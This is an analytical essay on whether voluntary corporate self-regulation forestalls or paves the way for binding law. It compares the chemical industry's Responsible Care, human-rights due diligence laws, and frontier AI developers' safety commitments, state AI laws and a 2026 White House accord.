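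Forestalling regulation leaves the neighbours no worse off in the first example. They suffer $25 million more harm from pollution than the law would have allowed, but they save the $25 million that a campaign would have cost. That result depends on their knowing what the companies have done. If the companies cut the harm by $10 million but persuade everyone that they have cut it by $35 million, the neighbours still don't campaign, and they end up $25 million worse off than if they had.

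The public would find a claim about smoke much easier to check than a developer's claim that it has made a catastrophe ten times less likely. Many of the people at risk also live in other countries and cannot campaign for an American law, so a developer that only wants to avoid such a law can ignore their losses.

Voluntary action can also postpone a law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models how activists, companies and regulators respond to one another over time, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay is especially harmful for frontier AI because, at the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of task that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

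### How it can lead to one

Legislators regulating a new hazard have to specify what companies must do, and companies that have already tried a measure can show whether it is workable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies "if-then commitments" as a key part of developers' safety frameworks. Under such a commitment, the developer must apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. A legislator can copy that structure or require every developer to have a framework.

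Government staff can learn from voluntary schemes too. At the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several companies agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. If a country with such a scheme later wanted inspectors, it would already have some people who had examined a frontier model.

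Companies that already take precautions may also want their rivals to be required to take them. Suppose one developer spends $200 million a year on safety testing and its rival spends nothing. A law requiring that testing would cost the first developer nothing extra and remove its rival's advantage. The law may also protect the first developer's reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) points out that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. But the first developer may not support a law requiring $400 million of testing a year.

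### What experiments on public support found

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test whether voluntary programmes by companies reduce demand for environmental regulation among voters, activists and government officials. They reached the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organisation. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

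Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that voluntary action could have the opposite effect. When companies announced that they were adopting practices such as sustainable forestry or keeping hens out of cages, public support for laws requiring those practices could rise, though the effect depended on people's politics. An announcement may draw attention to the problem or suggest that solving it is affordable.

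These results are compatible because Malhotra and colleagues studied support for laws stricter than the voluntary programme, while Dana and Nadler studied support for laws requiring the practice that companies had announced. A company's promise may therefore make it easier to pass a law with the same content and harder to pass a stronger one. If the same is true of AI, developers' safety frameworks would build support for laws that require frameworks and weaken support for licensing.

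The experiments measured what people wanted after hearing about a voluntary programme, not how legislators vote under pressure from lobbyists and party leaders. They also concerned familiar environmental problems, and people who think a technology might kill millions may be harder to satisfy with a voluntary promise.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows that a voluntary programme may add little. American companies created it in October 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

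Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste but set no amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so.

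King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions that 3,606 factories reported to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on how large a spill had to be before companies were required to report it. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size, product and year, and scored the factory by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

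The companies that joined the programme tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than similar companies. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a method that removes fixed differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme made members perform worse. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

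One innocent explanation is that members reported their emissions more accurately at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and left them with fewer easy improvements. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme worked as a "smoke screen" because membership made careful and careless companies look alike. Outsiders may then have turned their attention to non-members, speeding up non-members' improvement after 1990 while members continued at their old pace. Lenox later credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

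King and Lenox measured pollution, not legislation, so their study cannot show whether Responsible Care forestalled any law. The program did not prevent the 1992 federal rule on hazardous processes, which overlapped heavily with one of the industry's codes. But the study gives serious reason to worry about the second step of Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which the public judges what companies have done. An outsider who counted signatures and codes would have thought the members were doing much more than their emissions showed.

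### From the UN principles to European law

In 2003, before human-rights due diligence (HRDD) existed, a United Nations expert body approved a stronger alternative, draft norms that would have placed human-rights duties directly on companies. Business groups objected, and the following year governments declined to adopt the norms. The UN then appointed Ruggie, whose voluntary Guiding Principles it endorsed in 2011. The principles probably could not have forestalled the norms, which had already failed, but they may have made it easier for governments to avoid the subject for a while.

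France passed the first general diligence law six years after the UN Guiding Principles were endorsed. Deva credits the Principles with giving companies, governments and campaigners a shared language, based on a kind of check that businesses already carried out before takeovers. This is good evidence that voluntary diligence prepared for binding regulation, because legislators could adopt the process almost ready-made.

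The failure of the voluntary stage also strengthened the case for binding regulation. Deva concludes from the first 11 years of that stage that most businesses did not take the responsibility seriously. Another reason to regulate was the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh in April 2013, which killed more than 1,100 people, many of them making clothes for Western brands. French legislators who wanted a vigilance law cited the collapse repeatedly.

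In 2016 the German government asked companies to apply the Guiding Principles voluntarily, with a target of at least half of those with more than 500 employees doing so by 2020. The governing parties agreed in 2018 to legislate if companies fell short. The final survey found that only 13–17% met the requirements, and parliament passed a due diligence law in 2021. The voluntary approach delayed the law by up to five years, but it also produced evidence that made the law hard to oppose.

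The EU's due diligence directive took effect in July 2024, and by November the president of the European Commission had announced that she would reopen it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)* (2026) reports that the European Parliament then adopted its negotiating position by 382 votes to 249, with the main centre-right group voting alongside the far right. The final amendments of February 2026 exempted about 70% of the companies the directive had covered and removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan.

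Some companies wanted the EU's sustainability rules to bind their rivals too. More than 200 companies and investors, including Allianz, H&M and Nestlé, urged the EU not to weaken the rules. They lost to a campaign that presented the rules as bureaucratic and bad for competitiveness. Support from firms that already comply is therefore not enough to protect a law.

The core duty to carry out diligence survived. Most of the removed provisions went beyond the diligence process, above all the EU-wide liability rule. The main duties now apply from July 2029, 18 years after the UN endorsed the principles.

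### From company policies to AI laws

AI went through the same stages much faster. In July 2023, seven companies made safety commitments to the White House. They promised to keep them until regulation covering the same issues came into force, so the commitments were formally an interim measure. Companies began publishing their own policies for severe risks that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

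At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that the commitments drew on policies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risk below them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise but said that governments would have to back it with formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly.

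The EU's code of practice followed the Seoul commitments by only 14 months, and its signatories agree to much the same things. The companies' policies supplied content for the code but did not create the law behind it, since the Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021.

California's history fits the idea that voluntary practice sets an upper limit on the law. In 2024 legislators passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. New York's legislators similarly dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and kept the documentation requirements. Both states ended up with laws close to what the leading companies already did. We would expect this if voluntary diligence forestalls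 stricter regulation, but ordinary lobbying against expensive rules would have produced the same result.

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but allows the developer to rewrite it, so the law does not keep voluntary commitments in place. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It had committed in 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. A developer that stops alone loses ground to rivals that continue, so a promise to stop becomes harder to keep as competition gets tougher.

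This episode can support either side. Anyone who opposed a law because Anthropic had promised to pause was relying on a temporary promise. The episode also gives the company a good reason to want a law, because a binding rule that stopped every developer at the same point would remove the disadvantage of stopping first.

### How well developers have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of whether companies kept those commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each of the 16 signatories on public evidence that it had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%.

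Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Some of the eleven hardly developed models of their own, so they had little to protect. A company may also have sensible reasons not to describe its defences, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. A low score therefore shows only that the public cannot tell whether the company kept its word.

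A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies would have done without them. OpenAI, for example, was already testing its models for dangerous behaviour before July 2023, so it could meet the testing commitment by continuing to do so. The White House had not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

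The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, because signatories agreed to publish a framework. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave the 12 published frameworks low scores on 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. They allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It is harder to excuse their main complaint, that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether the company kept them.

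Developers have sometimes acted on their promises to their own disadvantage. In 2025, several announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. These cases show that voluntary restraint can affect a product, at least for a time, but the company still decides when a concern is serious enough to act on and when to resume.

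### The accord and the blocked bill

The next day, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House. That same day, opponents blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government access to their models before release.

The accord appears to forestall binding regulation. It covered nearly all the leading American developers, and Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced support for strict rules most when a whole industry joined. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to do. The accord therefore gave politicians a measure to cite while requiring little new from the industry.

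The timing does not prove that the accord stopped the bill. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", and a bill that the president opposed would have struggled anyway. Suppose the bill had a 90% chance of failing if the accord made no difference and was certain to fail if it did. Its failure would be only about 1.1 times as likely in the second case, so it would be weak evidence that the accord mattered. The case would be stronger if a legislator who had supported compulsory access then cited the accord as a reason to wait.

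Those who think voluntary diligence prepares the way for binding regulation can cite the accord, which says that "over time" it may make sense to codify its steps. On this view, if the companies build internal controls and learn to work with outside auditors, Congress will have a tested model to copy. But those steps are controls, audits and board committees. A law that codified them would make due diligence compulsory, but it would not give the government access before release, as the blocked bill would have done.

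The accord did not end the pressure for legislation either, since the outline of the SAFE AI Act followed in November. The accord may still turn out to have delayed a law, shaped one or done neither, and two events on one day are too little evidence to tell which.

### What tips the balance

Companies volunteer more when they expect that doing less would bring a law. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. The nuclear industry's own inspectors could count on the regulator's backing, whereas Responsible Care could only embarrass companies. For AI developers, Trump's promise weakened the threat of federal regulation, but state laws and pending bills maintained some pressure. In Maxwell and colleagues' model,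 preemption would raise the cost of campaigning, because people who had failed in Washington could no longer turn to California.

The threat works properly only if outsiders can see what companies are doing. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it. The chemical industry eventually moved that way, and by 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The AI accord promises an external auditor from the start, which improves on the 2023 commitments if the auditor's findings reach people outside the company.

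A deadline matters because without one, anyone who opposes a law can keep putting it off. Germany had a deadline, a target and a survey to show whether companies had met it. The White House commitments were to last until regulation was in place, but nobody had to produce the regulation. The accord is equally open-ended. Even a statutory deadline can slip. The EU twice postponed the deadline for writing its diligence directive into national law, from 2026 to 2028. But postponing a deadline requires a public decision, and an open-ended promise can lapse without one.

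These conditions affect whether voluntary diligence becomes law more than whether that law includes a power to refuse approval. The diligence laws and SB 53 turned a company's process into a legal duty but left the company to decide whether to proceed. The EU's AI Act does let officials withdraw a model, but that power did not come from the companies' frameworks. Governments mostly created the older approval requirements after people had died, as in the sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937 and the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

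American aviation is an encouraging exception. In the 1920s aircraft makers and operators asked for federal regulation because they thought few people would fly until flying was safer. Congress responded in 1926 with a law under which the government certified aircraft and licensed pilots, and could refuse to do either. AI developers have less reason to ask for licensing, since they have found plenty of customers without it.
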